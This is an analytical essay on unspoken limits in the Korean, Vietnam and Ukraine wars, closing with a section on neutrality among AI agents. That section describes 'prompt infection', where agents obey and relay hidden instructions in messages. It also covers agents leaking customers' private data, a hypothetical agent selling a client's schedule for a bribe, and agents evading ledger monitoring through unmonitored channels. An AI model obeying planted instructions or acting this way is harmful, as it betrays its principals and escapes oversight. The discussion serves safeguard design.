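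American officials had considered the danger. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, traced their views through memos and intelligence reports. Between July 2 and August 25, the National Security Council went from barely discussing Chinese intervention in its reports to calling it a strong possibility. A few State Department officials took the October warnings very seriously, and President Harry Truman grew more worried as the warnings mounted. But the prevailing view, which the CIA shared, was that China would increase its covert help and avoid full-scale war. Officials thought that entering the war would not serve China's interests and that the best time to do so had passed.

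Everyone knew where the 38th parallel was, but it was less clear what crossing it meant. North Korea had crossed first, and Washington could reasonably think that the invasion had already ended the line's status as a boundary. Zhou's distinction between American and South Korean troops was also hard to apply, since both served under MacArthur and the South Koreans were already across when Zhou explained it to Panikkar.

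The choice of messenger made this worse because many State Department officials distrusted Panikkar. His reports also changed within days. According to DVIDS, a US military news service, he reported on September 25 that China seemed unlikely to intervene, then days later reported strong support for intervention among Chinese leaders.

Chinese leaders saw a much larger threat than the loss of North Korea. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (Kirk, 1950) relays Panikkar's account of their reasoning. They believed that if the United States entered North Korea, it meant to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who had fled to Taiwan in 1949. The Truman administration wanted to unify Korea and did not want a war with China, but sending an army toward the Chinese border gave Chinese leaders little reason to believe this.

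Calling the warning a bluff was less foolish than it now looks, because the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, was himself hesitating. At about the time Zhou spoke to Panikkar, Mao told Stalin that he had planned to send several divisions if the enemy crossed the parallel but now had second thoughts. In the message, published by the Wilson Center, he said his troops were extremely poorly equipped and that he feared an open conflict with the United States. By October 13 he had decided to enter the war. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, Mao (1950) reported that the party leadership favored entering even without Soviet air support, and that the army could attack South Korean units first.

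China hid its army's arrival from the Americans. This gave it surprise in battle, but letting them see the army would have made China's threat more believable and given Washington more reason to stop.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling attributed China's entry mainly to the tactical need to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea. He did not think a sudden change in American conduct had released China from an obligation to stay out. This seems to underrate the importance of the 38th parallel, which Zhou named in his warning and Mao in his original plan. But if Schelling is right about the motive, stopping farther north might still have prevented the November disaster. An advance to the peninsula's narrow "waist" would not have signaled an intention to go farther, though nobody can be sure Mao would have accepted it.

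Once its own army was winning, China treated the parallel much as the Americans had. On December 13 Zhou wrote that the 38th parallel no longer existed, according to the Wilson Center, and within weeks Chinese troops had crossed it and taken Seoul. By the summer of 1951 the front had settled near the parallel again, and the two sides began talks. The parallel restrained both armies far more now that they were exhausted than it had restrained either one when it was winning.

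### The limits that held

Both sides left some important targets alone for nearly three years after China entered.

| Limit | How the other side learned of it | Why it held |
|---|---|---|
| UN forces did not bomb China | Washington's refusal to allow it became public | Mainly choice, though the United States had few aircraft to spare |
| Communist forces did not attack bases in Japan | The Americans inferred it | China lacked the means, and the Soviet Union chose not to |
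| Communist forces did not bomb Pusan or other southern ports | The Americans inferred it | At first mainly lack of airfields, later also choice |
| Nobody used nuclear weapons | Both sides inferred it, since Washington never ruled them out | American choice, while the Soviet Union had few bombs |
| China fought as "volunteers", and Soviet pilots posed as Chinese or Koreans | China announced its label, and the Americans saw through both | Choice |
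| Chiang's army stayed on Taiwan | Washington turned down his offer of troops | Choice, and doubts about the army's quality |

MacArthur thought the limits favored China, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951 after he complained about them in public. The Senate then held closed hearings and published transcripts with the sensitive parts cut. Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired* describes the cut testimony. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the senators that the Chinese had not used aircraft against American front-line troops, ports, ships or bases in Japan, and concluded that the Americans were fighting under "rather favorable rules".

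George Marshall, the secretary of defense, explained that the Joint Chiefs had told him ending the mutual restraint would hurt their troops more than bombing China would help them. He pointed out that American planes stood wing tip to wing tip on a few airfields, and that American trucks could drive at any hour while the Chinese had to move supplies at night. The army's chief of staff, Joe Collins, recalled that during the evacuation of an American corps from the port of Hungnam in December 1950, he had feared that bombing China would bring in Soviet planes and perhaps submarines while the troops were packed into commercial ships.

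The nuclear limit was the least secure. The United States had more than 450 nuclear weapons when the war began and the Soviet Union had about 25, according to Small Wars Journal. In January 1952 Truman considered an ultimatum threatening all-out war with China and the Soviet Union, and three months later the Joint Chiefs recommended using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, Forces News reports. Truman neither issued the ultimatum nor used the weapons. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, also considered using them. Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War* recounts that in 1956 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, revealed that he had sent Beijing a nuclear warning and suggested that it had worked. Stalin's death in March 1953 may explain the armistice that July at least as well as the warning does.

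Schelling thought the limit against using nuclear weapons grew stronger the longer it held. Each year without a nuclear attack made the next leader more likely to see one as a grave step, so American restraint in Korea helped to establish the rule for later wars.

### The air war that both sides hid

Governments feared direct combat between American and Soviet forces more than the breach of any other limit, but it began within months of the war's start. Stalin sent fighter regiments to airfields in northeastern China, and the US Air Force first met their MiG-15 jets in November 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*.

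The Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms and flew planes in North Korean colors. According to Zhang (2002), in *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War*, which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, they were also told not to fly over the sea or close to the front, and not to speak Russian on the radio. The radio rule did not work well. An American who listened in on the battles recalled in *American Heritage* that he had heard Russians directing the battles.

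American intelligence agencies knew that Soviet forces were fighting in Korea. *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that describe a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the war, with more than 150 aircraft flying combat missions each day. Over the whole war, an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. Soviet records list 1,097 aircraft shot down by these forces, far more than American records show. Washington could have embarrassed Moscow by exposing the Soviet role, but chose not to reveal it.

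In *Secret Wars*, Carson (2018) explains the silence as an effort by both governments to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded attacks on Soviet bases. Truman would then have had to widen the war or look weak. If he had widened it, Soviet leaders would have faced the same choice. By keeping quiet, each government avoided putting the other in that position.

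Each government also learned something about the other from the secrecy. Stalin knew that disguising his pilots would not fool the Americans, but the disguises showed them that he would fight for North Korea and still wanted to avoid an open war. Washington's silence sent him a similar signal.

Carson borrows "backstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theater. People play a role in front of an audience and drop it when out of sight, and others often help them save face. In Carson's version, the performance is a limited war in Korea and the audience is mostly the public at home. Backstage, the two powers could break a limit without having to treat it as broken. His earlier article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) calls this cooperation "tacit collusion" because neither side had to propose it.

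Under the theory, the limit in Korea becomes "no acknowledged combat between Soviet and American forces". That rule lasted, while the stricter rule of no combat at all failed almost at once. The lasting rule still marked a difference in kind, because a government either admits that it is fighting or does not.

### How well does secrecy explain it?

The declassified records that Carson found are strong evidence that American officials did not stay silent out of ignorance. They show that officials foresaw and then tracked the casualties that covert Soviet and Chinese forces inflicted. The motive for the silence is less certain. A public accusation might have revealed how American intelligence listened to Soviet pilots, and the Senate's censors cut testimony partly to protect such sources. Officials may have kept quiet both to protect these sources and to keep the war limited.

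Goddard (2020), in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced three largely admiring reviews of Carson's book. One reviewer, John Schuessler, credited its theory with correctly explaining 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. He also found a tension in the theory, which requires a wider war to be so damaging that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they go to great lengths to prevent it. He suggested that secret wars happen where the stakes are only moderate. On this view, Moscow could accept fighting under restrictions because it could tolerate losing North Korea.

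Whether a state can hide an intervention also depends on its size. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, noted that China had to intervene massively to save North Korea, which made real secrecy impossible. That explains why China settled for calling its soldiers volunteers, while the Soviet Union could hide a few air divisions. Jessica Weeks wondered why elected leaders would choose secrecy, since hiding a military response can make them look passive, and dishonest if it leaks. Carson agreed that a hidden response has this drawback and said that leaders sometimes pair it with a more restrained public one.

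Citizens cannot judge a war whose main danger their government is hiding. Winter-Levy asks how to judge elected leaders who deceive the public because they reasonably want to avoid a wider war, and thinks Carson could have said more about this.

### Restraint or lack of means?

A government deserves credit for restraint only if it could have gone further and had some reason to. By this test, China's early record of restraint is weak. In December 1950 its leaders approved a plan to base about 350 planes in Korea by the following April to support their ground troops. Their MiG-15s could fly only about 150 miles from base, so they needed airfields on the peninsula. Chinese troops put some two million days of labor into building them, Zhang found, and UN aircraft attacked the sites 72 times. In December 1951 Beijing gave up on using them.

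In the spring of 1951, China assigned two bomber divisions to the war, with American warships and the airfields at Seoul as their main targets. Zhang says that Beijing held back from attacks south of the parallel because the Americans were not attacking Chinese territory. This may be true, but bombers flying that far without fighter escorts would have suffered terrible losses, and fear of those losses would have been enough to keep Beijing from sending them.

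The evidence for restraint is better for 1952. American aircraft bombed North Korea's hydroelectric stations that June, and the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked for night raids on airfields and barracks in the South. Stalin feared escalation and warned Mao that the Chinese "volunteers" could not attack from the air, because an air force belonged to the state. Everyone involved knew that the volunteers were regular soldiers, but the label now gave Stalin a reason to refuse an ally. North Korean pilots still harassed UN forces at night in small biplanes.

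The Soviet Union had more room to escalate. Bradley told the senators that it had 35 divisions in the Far East and about 85 submarines near Korea, and that a full Soviet attack could make it hard to supply or even evacuate the American army. Stalin never ordered such an attack, partly because the Soviet economy was weak. By April 1952 the Soviet Union had delivered equipment for only 4 of the 16 Chinese divisions it had promised to outfit. But the submarines were already in the area and did not depend on new production, so fear of war with the United States probably mattered more.

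The United States held back partly because it was short of aircraft. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, testified that the war in Korea was already using 80 to 85 percent of American tactical air capacity. Even four times as many air groups, he said, would be a drop in the bucket over China. This shortage ruled out a decisive air campaign against China, but not raids on the MiG bases just across the border. According to its synopsis at Blackwell's, *Sanctuary in the Korean War* (Bellamy 2012) argues that the United States could have struck Chinese forces there and held back for political reasons.

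Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, which fits Schelling's theory, since nothing else enforces tacit limits. The theory is weaker on whether soldiers will comply. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* objects that it could require commanders to hold back just as they were gaining the upper hand, which most would have found ridiculous. MacArthur certainly found it so. In Korea the limits held best where civilian leaders controlled the weapons and breaking the rule would have exposed their own side to something worse.

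Stalin's caution hurt China badly. Soviet pilots stayed well behind the front, and in early 1951 the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, complained that only 60 to 70 percent of supplies were reaching his soldiers. China ended the war owing the Soviet Union about $650 million. Koreans had no sanctuary. American bombers destroyed most of the North's cities with conventional weapons, and between two and three million people died in the war, most of them Korean.

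## Unspoken limits in Vietnam and Ukraine

In 1965 the United States was again bombing a communist neighbor of China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia in 1950, when Washington dismissed China's warnings about Korea. *Washington Deterred* traces how memory of the defeat that followed fed American fears that China would enter the Vietnam War. Chinese leaders also remembered 1950 and wanted Washington to believe their warnings this time.

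### China's message and its messengers

*Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen, 2005) examines how China and the United States signaled to each other in 1965. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, first tried to send a message through Ayub Khan, the president of Pakistan, who was on good terms with China and about to visit Washington. When they met in Karachi on April 2, Zhou asked him to pass on three points: China would not provoke a war with the United States, it meant what it said, and it was prepared (Wilson Center, *Excerpt from a Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Pakistani President Ayub Khan*, 1965). Zhou recalled that the Americans had ignored a warning sent through India in 1950, and added that "our friend has changed this time".

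President Lyndon Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit. By May 16 Zhou had expanded the message to four sentences, which he recited to two envoys of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting in South Vietnam. According to the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), the fourth sentence was that the war would have no limits if the United States extended it to Chinese territory. On May 31 China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, gave the message to Donald Hopson, Britain's representative in Beijing.

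This time the warning got through. In early June, William Bundy, who now held Rusk's old job, wrote to Rusk in his *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Bundy)* that Chen Yi had obviously meant his words for Washington. He added that the same message had not clearly arrived through Ayub. Bundy had already told the British that they could let Chen Yi know the Americans had received the message, an acknowledgment nobody had sent China in 1950.

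Bundy took Chen Yi to mean that China would stay out unless the United States attacked China itself, but would commit itself fully if it did come in. Zhou had told the Vietnamese envoys more broadly that China would go to Vietnam if Vietnam needed it, as it had gone to Korea. Washington still had to guess what China would do if American troops invaded North Vietnam. Bundy was cautious, and The Press' *U.S. Aims in Vietnam* (1965) reported in August that he thought the chances of Chinese involvement "might become very great" if the United States tried to overthrow the government in Hanoi.

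American diplomats also told China, at regular talks between ambassadors in Warsaw, that the United States did not intend to fight it. Zhou complained to Ayub that Washington was trying to separate China from Vietnam and leave Vietnam isolated. He had a point, since assuring a bystander usually helps isolate the country under attack. Johnson kept sending the message anyway, and in June 1967 he gave it to the Romanian prime minister, who was about to visit Beijing.

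### What the United States left alone

Johnson never sent an army into North Vietnam. For much of the bombing campaign of 1965–68, American pilots also had to stay 25 to 30 nautical miles from the Chinese border. They needed special permission to attack within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of Haiphong, the main port. Soviet ships unloaded at Haiphong, so a stray bomb there could have killed Soviet sailors. The border strip left pilots some room for error, but a jet flying at 500 knots crosses 25 nautical miles in three minutes.

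Washington relaxed the bombing rules, allowing attacks on fuel depots near Hanoi and Haiphong in 1966 and on some targets inside the border strip in August 1967. That month China shot down two American jets that had strayed into its airspace, and neither government took the matter further.

Late in 1965, the American intelligence estimate *SNIE 10-12-65* (1965) considered a plan to mine North Vietnam's main ports, with enough warning for ships to leave first. Johnson never carried it out. President Richard Nixon mined the ports in May 1972, giving ships three days to leave, and neither China nor the Soviet Union intervened. But Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and Chinese leaders by then feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, so their restraint is weak evidence that mining would have been safe in 1965.

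### Chinese soldiers in North Vietnam

The CIA's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (1965) judged in June that China was trying to deter American attacks on the North without provoking an attack on itself. Chinese soldiers began moving into North Vietnam that month, and about 320,000 served there in rotation over the next few years. Their number peaked at 170,000, according to The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia*.

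The Chinese troops fired anti-aircraft guns, repaired railways and bridges, and built roads, airfields and coastal defenses. This freed North Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the South. More than 1,000 of the Chinese troops died, many in American bombing. Beijing did not announce the deployment. American intelligence detected it but greatly underestimated the number of troops.

China had also planned for something worse. According to Zhai, in *Beijing and Vietnam Conflict 1964 1965*, senior Chinese and North Vietnamese officers agreed in June 1965 on what China would do at each stage:

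| What the United States did | What China would do |
|---|---|
| Continued the war as it was | Send aid while North Vietnam did its own fighting |
| Supported a South Vietnamese attack on the North with ships and aircraft | Send its own navy and air force |
| Invaded the North with ground troops | Send its army as a reserve, to fight when necessary |

The plan drew much clearer lines than Chen Yi's message, but it was secret, so it could not deter anyone. The troops were a better signal, because an American army heading for Hanoi would have run into them. The National Interest relays a Chinese view that this deterrence prevented another Korean War. The deterrence probably helped, but Johnson did not want to invade the North anyway.

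### The war spreads into Laos and Cambodia

Limits on fighting in North Vietnam pushed some of the war into neighboring countries. The 1962 agreement on Laos had failed to remove North Vietnamese troops, who moved men and supplies to the South through Laos and later Cambodia. The United States would not invade the North to stop them at the source, so it attacked the routes.

In June 1964 the North Vietnamese prime minister, Pham Van Dong, promised a Canadian diplomat that his country "will not enter the war", although it was already helping the rebels in the South. The *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 1*, part of a secret American history of the war, suggests that he may not have counted the existing level of help as entering the war. He also complained that American aircraft entered North Vietnamese airspace from Laos every day.

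Cambodia was neutral, but its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, could not force the Vietnamese communists off its territory. In a letter to a newspaper in June 1965, he admitted that China would swallow him if it gained power in the region. Bundy thought the letter sounded genuine and almost desperate.

In March 1969 Nixon began secretly bombing the communist bases in Cambodia. Hanoi could hardly protest without admitting that its troops were there, and Sihanouk mostly kept quiet too. Carson's account of Soviet pilots in Korea describes a similar silence, but in Cambodia it helped the fighting spread. After Sihanouk's government overthrew him in March 1970, American and South Vietnamese troops invaded Cambodia, and the country fell into civil war. South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos the next year with American air support.

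By August 1973 the United States had dropped about 500,000 tons of bombs on Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists, won the civil war in 1975, and between 1.5 and 2 million people died under their rule. Historians disagree about how much the bombing helped the Khmer Rouge recruit.

The great powers avoided open war with one another throughout, but did little to restrain the states they were helping. Radchenko explains in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* that China and the Soviet Union each used the war to prove itself a credible ally and make the other look like a poor one. That gave both a strong reason to keep sending weapons to Hanoi.

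### Did the limits prolong the war?

Critics of Johnson's restraint think he let fear of China decide the war. HistoryNet argues that the United States missed a chance in 1965 to threaten North Vietnam with an invasion with limited aims. The North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, urged his officers to press the Americans hard without provoking a ground war in the North, "no matter how limited". The general who ran the supply trail also feared an invasion. On this view, Hanoi could send its army south because it did not need to defend its own coast.

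Giap's fear shows that an invasion would have hurt North Vietnam, but it doesn't show that China would have stayed out. The 1965 plan is evidence that China might well have entered the war. Zhai concludes that invading the North would have created a real danger of war with China, and that Johnson had learned the right lesson from Korea.

The critics have a stronger case for blocking the trail in Laos, which the 1965 plan did not cover. Blocking it would have taken tens of thousands of American troops, perhaps for years, in mountains where they were hard to supply. It might have slowed Hanoi's war without ending it, because many of the fighters in the South were southerners. Hanoi's calculations remain hard to check; *International Peace Initiatives*, a history of third-party attempts to end the war, calls the North Vietnamese evidence "lamentably incomplete".

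The limits probably lengthened the Vietnam War, because they kept the fighting at a level that Washington, Moscow and Beijing could each sustain, so none of them had to choose quickly between winning and settling. The Vietnamese suffered most from this. Perhaps 2 to 3 million of them died, compared with nearly 60,000 Americans.

### Outside help in the war over Ukraine

As of December 5, 2026, no NATO member had openly sent troops to fight Russia or tried to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Russia had not openly attacked the bases and railways in NATO countries that supply Ukraine's army. Neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

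Even so, North Korea joined Russia's war against Ukraine in late 2024, sending more than 10,000 soldiers to help retake land that Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. NATO members did not send soldiers in response.

Ukraine's supporters were less consistent about weapons. They held back several kinds for fear of Russia's reaction, then supplied them months or years later.

| Help for Ukraine | Earlier position | What changed |
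|---|---|---|
| Western battle tanks | Withheld through 2022 | Britain, Germany and the United States agreed to send them in January 2023 |
| American F-16 fighters | President Joe Biden refused in January 2023 | Washington let allies send theirs that August, and the first arrived in the summer of 2024 |
| ATACMS, an American missile with a range of up to 300 km | Withheld through 2022 | A shorter-range version arrived in October 2023 and the longer-range one in spring 2024 |
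| Use of American weapons on Russian territory | Forbidden | Allowed near Kharkiv in May 2024 and deeper inside Russia that November |

Schelling would have expected the limits on weapons to erode and the limit on troops to last, because a missile that flies 300 kilometers differs only in degree from one that flies 80, while NATO soldiers in combat would be a new kind of involvement. Russia threatened retaliation at several of these steps. In November 2024 it loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack NATO.

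### Tests of the limits in 2025 and 2026

On September 10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO jets shot some of them down. Nine days later, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO jets intercepted them but did not fire.

In July 2026 a Russian missile landed in Poland. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian missile lands in Poland during Ukraine strikes*, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said it had posed no direct threat and that Poland would have intercepted it if it had kept flying. Arab News' *Senior NATO commander warns Putin is becoming more cavalier* (2026) reported a September warning from NATO's deputy commander that President Vladimir Putin was becoming more willing to take risks.

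Three Russian cruise missiles then fell in southeastern Poland on November 20, 2026. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that they landed about 35 kilometers from European troops practicing for a possible postwar peacekeeping mission in Ukraine. Tusk called the strikes an intentional provocation (The Irish Times, *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland*, 2026). France responded that the peacekeeping force could deploy "tomorrow if necessary" (Livingstone, *‘Not an accident’*, 2026).

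Ukraine has asked Poland and other European supporters to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukrainian territory, and the strikes prompted fresh calls in Poland to do so. The Polish foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued in November that shooting down an approaching missile at Ukraine's request would count as self-defense. By December 2 he was more careful, saying that Poland should study whether the proposal was practical before deciding, according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones* (2026). *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right* (Katola, 2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the same day that Poland had the right to shoot the missiles down. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had said the day before that the allies had reached no consensus.

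Such a policy would not necessarily bring NATO and Russian forces into combat, because cruise missiles carry no crew. The two sides could come to accept a new tacit limit that allows fire only at unmanned weapons heading for Poland. But a missile can change course, so Polish crews would have to guess where it was going. They would also have to decide how deep inside Ukraine to intercept missiles, and a limit set at any such distance would be easier to extend than one set at the border.

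Governments also disagree about how clearly to state their limits. Rutte said on December 2 that NATO deliberately leaves some doubt about what would trigger its promise of collective defense, but that Russia surely knows where the red lines are. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wanted the allies to draw lines and keep to them, because Russia was "pushing and pushing". Both approaches are risky, because Russia could safely do anything just short of a published line but could cross a vague one by mistake, as the United States did in Korea.

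Germany summoned the Russian ambassador on December 3 after a Russian drone strike damaged the German embassy in Kyiv. On December 5, Arab News' *Russia steps up pressure on Europe* (2026) reported that Germany's military chief had called the missiles in Poland a clear signal to the West. Moscow has repeatedly denied that it plans to attack NATO.

### Careful steps or too much caution?

Supporters of the gradual approach point out that NATO and Russia have avoided open war for almost five years while Ukraine has received a large modern arsenal. Each small step let Western governments see how Russia reacted before they took the next. William Burns, who ran the CIA under Biden, later said there had been a genuine risk in autumn 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons.

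Critics reply that Russia made threats at one step after another but never carried out the worst of them. Ukrainians were dying while their supporters debated each weapon, and the delays gave Russia's army time to prepare. It laid deep minefields in southern Ukraine before Western tanks arrived in 2023 and moved many of its aircraft to bases farther away before Ukraine could fire American missiles into Russia.

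Russia's mild reactions fit both accounts. It may never have intended to attack NATO over tanks or missiles, or it may have tolerated them because they came slowly and in small numbers. The critics have a stronger case about the later decisions. In the autumn of 2022, Russian forces were retreating and Western governments knew little about how Putin would respond to further losses. By 2024 they had two years of evidence, and they learned less from further delay while Russia continued to adapt.

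If Russia is losing, it may also become more dangerous to its neighbors. Rutte said on December 1, 2026, that Russia was losing more than 50,000 soldiers a month, killed or wounded, and described the recent incidents as the acts of a desperate country. A government in that position has more reason to take risks to frighten its enemy's supporters. Rubio warned the next day that the war could spread to other countries, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine war risks spreading to other countries, warns Rubio* (2026).

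### Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine compared

| | Korea, 1950–53 | Vietnam, 1965–73 | Ukraine, since 2022 (as of December 5, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | Everyone could find the 38th parallel, but the sides disagreed about what crossing it meant | Attacking China was clearly over the line, and invading the North probably was | Open combat between NATO and Russia is clearly over the line, but limits on weapons have shifted |
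| Visibility of violations | Intelligence agencies saw them and the public mostly did not | Both sides hid a good deal, especially in Laos and Cambodia | The public often sees attacks within hours, though sabotage is easier to deny |
| Contact between leaders | Warnings through a distrusted intermediary | Ambassadors' talks in Warsaw, and messages through Britain and others | Direct talks between American and Russian officials |
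| Pressure at home | MacArthur and his supporters wanted to widen the war | First to hit the North harder, later to leave | Poland and Estonia want a firmer response, while the allies disagree on how far to go |

Better contact seems to have helped in Vietnam, where China repeated a short message until it knew the Americans had heard it. In the war over Ukraine, the two sides understand each other's words well enough, but they want different things. *Russia Revives Demand That NATO Retrench to Secure Ukraine Deal* (Troianovski, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports that at talks in November 2026, Russian officials handed over a paper that repeated demands from before the invasion, in places word for word.

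Visibility may make restraint harder now than it did in the Korean War. Truman could keep quiet about Soviet pilots because few Americans knew about them. In November 2026 a surveillance camera recorded the flash of an explosion near the Polish village of Chmielek, and prosecutors traced the missiles to a factory in Dubna, Russia. Tusk could still choose a mild response, but he had to defend it in public.

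## Neutrality and separation among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps, using tools, on someone's behalf. The person, firm or government it acts for is its principal. Agents with different principals already share websites, networks and software tools, so a dispute between two agents can affect others that are not involved.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, discusses how containing such a dispute depends on who controls the place where the agents meet. A single organization that runs every agent can stop any of them. In a marketplace with agreed rules, the operator can step in. On the open internet, no authority sets rules for everyone. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, agents designed to coordinate were still rare, so there is little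 direct evidence about conflicts between them.

### Two purchasing agents fall out

Suppose two hospital groups, Fenwick and Marlow, each use an agent to buy equipment in an online marketplace. A wholesaler mistakenly confirms both groups' orders for the same 500 infusion pumps. Fenwick's agent sends the wholesaler thousands of requests to lock in its order. Marlow's agent responds by posting bad reviews of Fenwick in the marketplace's reputation system. A third agent, run by a freight company called Tolland, books deliveries for both hospital groups.

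Tolland's agent joins the dispute if it starts delaying Marlow's trucks at Fenwick's request. The dispute damages a shared service if the flood of requests slows the wholesaler's ordering system for every other hospital. It can also draw in the principals, who may cancel contracts, sue each other or, if they are governments, retaliate by other means.

An agent can join a conflict that its principal never chose to enter. Reid and colleagues describe "prompt infection", in which an agent reads a message containing hidden instructions, obeys them and passes them on. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions. An outsider has to persuade, pay or attack a state to bring it into a war, but might bring in Tolland's agent just by hiding instructions in a delivery note.

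Other agents may make a conflict worse without taking a side. If the price of pumps jumps, agents for other hospitals may all start stockpiling them at once. Automated trading contributed to a similar chain reaction in the "flash crash" of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off American share values.

### What a neutral agent would have to do

If Tolland's agent were neutral, it would apply the same rules to both sides and give neither of them computing power, data or relayed messages for use against the other. It could still deliver their ordinary orders. The limit on messages is stricter than the Hague rules, which let a neutral carry both sides' telegrams, but the extra strictness makes sense because a message to an agent can itself be an attack.

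An agent can easily break the duty to keep customers' data private by accident. If Fenwick's agent asks for a truck on Tuesday, Tolland's agent, trying to help, might explain that another hospital group has booked them all until Thursday. Reid and colleagues note that agents told to keep information private routinely disclose it in this way. Tolland could keep each customer's data in a separate workspace. It could also give its agent placeholders instead of real names and dates, and have separate software fill in only what each recipient may see.

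Clever arguments are another danger. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Fenwick's agent might convince Tolland's that Marlow had canceled its deliveries. Tolland would be safer if its agent lacked permission to change one customer's bookings at another's request.

Equal rules can have unequal effects. If Tolland sells priority delivery to the highest bidder, the richer hospital group gets the trucks, much as Britain gained more than Germany from American neutrality before 1917. If Fenwick is lying about its order, Tolland's neutrality leaves Marlow to deal with the fraud without Tolland's help. Marlow can at least go to court or use the marketplace's dispute process, while two governments in the same position might have no judge that both accept.

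### Making the promise believable

Marlow has to know which agents belong to Tolland, because Tolland could otherwise abstain under one name and help Fenwick under another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes giving each agent, and any agents it creates, a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The paper is mainly about the risk that many limited agents could together reach human-level general intelligence, but several of its safeguards would also help to contain disputes.

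The open internet is far from having such identities. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. According to Reid and colleagues, technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

Marlow also needs evidence that Tolland has abstained. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so that any change to an old entry can be detected. But the ledger cannot show that nothing happened outside it. A ledger with no record of a leak to Fenwick is good evidence of abstention if Tolland's agent can communicate only through monitored channels, but very weak evidence if the agent can open a new channel whenever it likes.

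Finally, Tolland has to accept the losses that come with neutrality. Suppose Fenwick offers it $50,000 for Marlow's delivery schedule. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents post a bond before taking on sensitive work and lose it if an independent AI overseer confirms misconduct. With a $200,000 bond and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $40,000, so selling the schedule is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection passes 25%. But the bond does not compensate Tolland if Fenwick takes its orders elsewhere, so neutrality may still require a principal that can afford to lose that business.

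### Microsoft's "Digital Switzerland"

Cloud and network companies often serve both sides of a conflict. In a February 2017 speech, reproduced in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), the company's president, Brad Smith, proposed that the technology industry become a "neutral Digital Switzerland". He promised to protect customers everywhere and not to help attack them anywhere, a policy of "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". He also called for a treaty to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime, and for an independent body that would publish evidence of which state was behind an attack.

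The Internet Governance Project's *Searching for that neutral digital Switzerland* (2017) took neutrality to mean that companies would look after their customers whatever governments demanded. In 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to defend all customers and take no part in offensive operations, according to the accord's *Year 7 Report*.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that position much harder to hold, as Axios' *Microsoft* (2022) reported. On March 4, 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia and said it was working "in lockstep" with the American, British and EU authorities. It was also helping Ukraine defend its networks and had acted against Russian attacks on more than 20 Ukrainian organizations.

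Defending Ukrainian customers was consistent with the 2017 promise. Refusing new Russian customers was not impartial, though Switzerland also adopted sanctions against Russia in 2022. Switzerland could have declined, but a company must obey the sanctions laws of the countries where it operates, so any large provider probably cannot be fully neutral when its home government takes sides.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The unit had reportedly used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company." A neutral that lends nobody computing power for use against others would have refused the work from the start, though critics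 could call the decision to cut off services taking sides.

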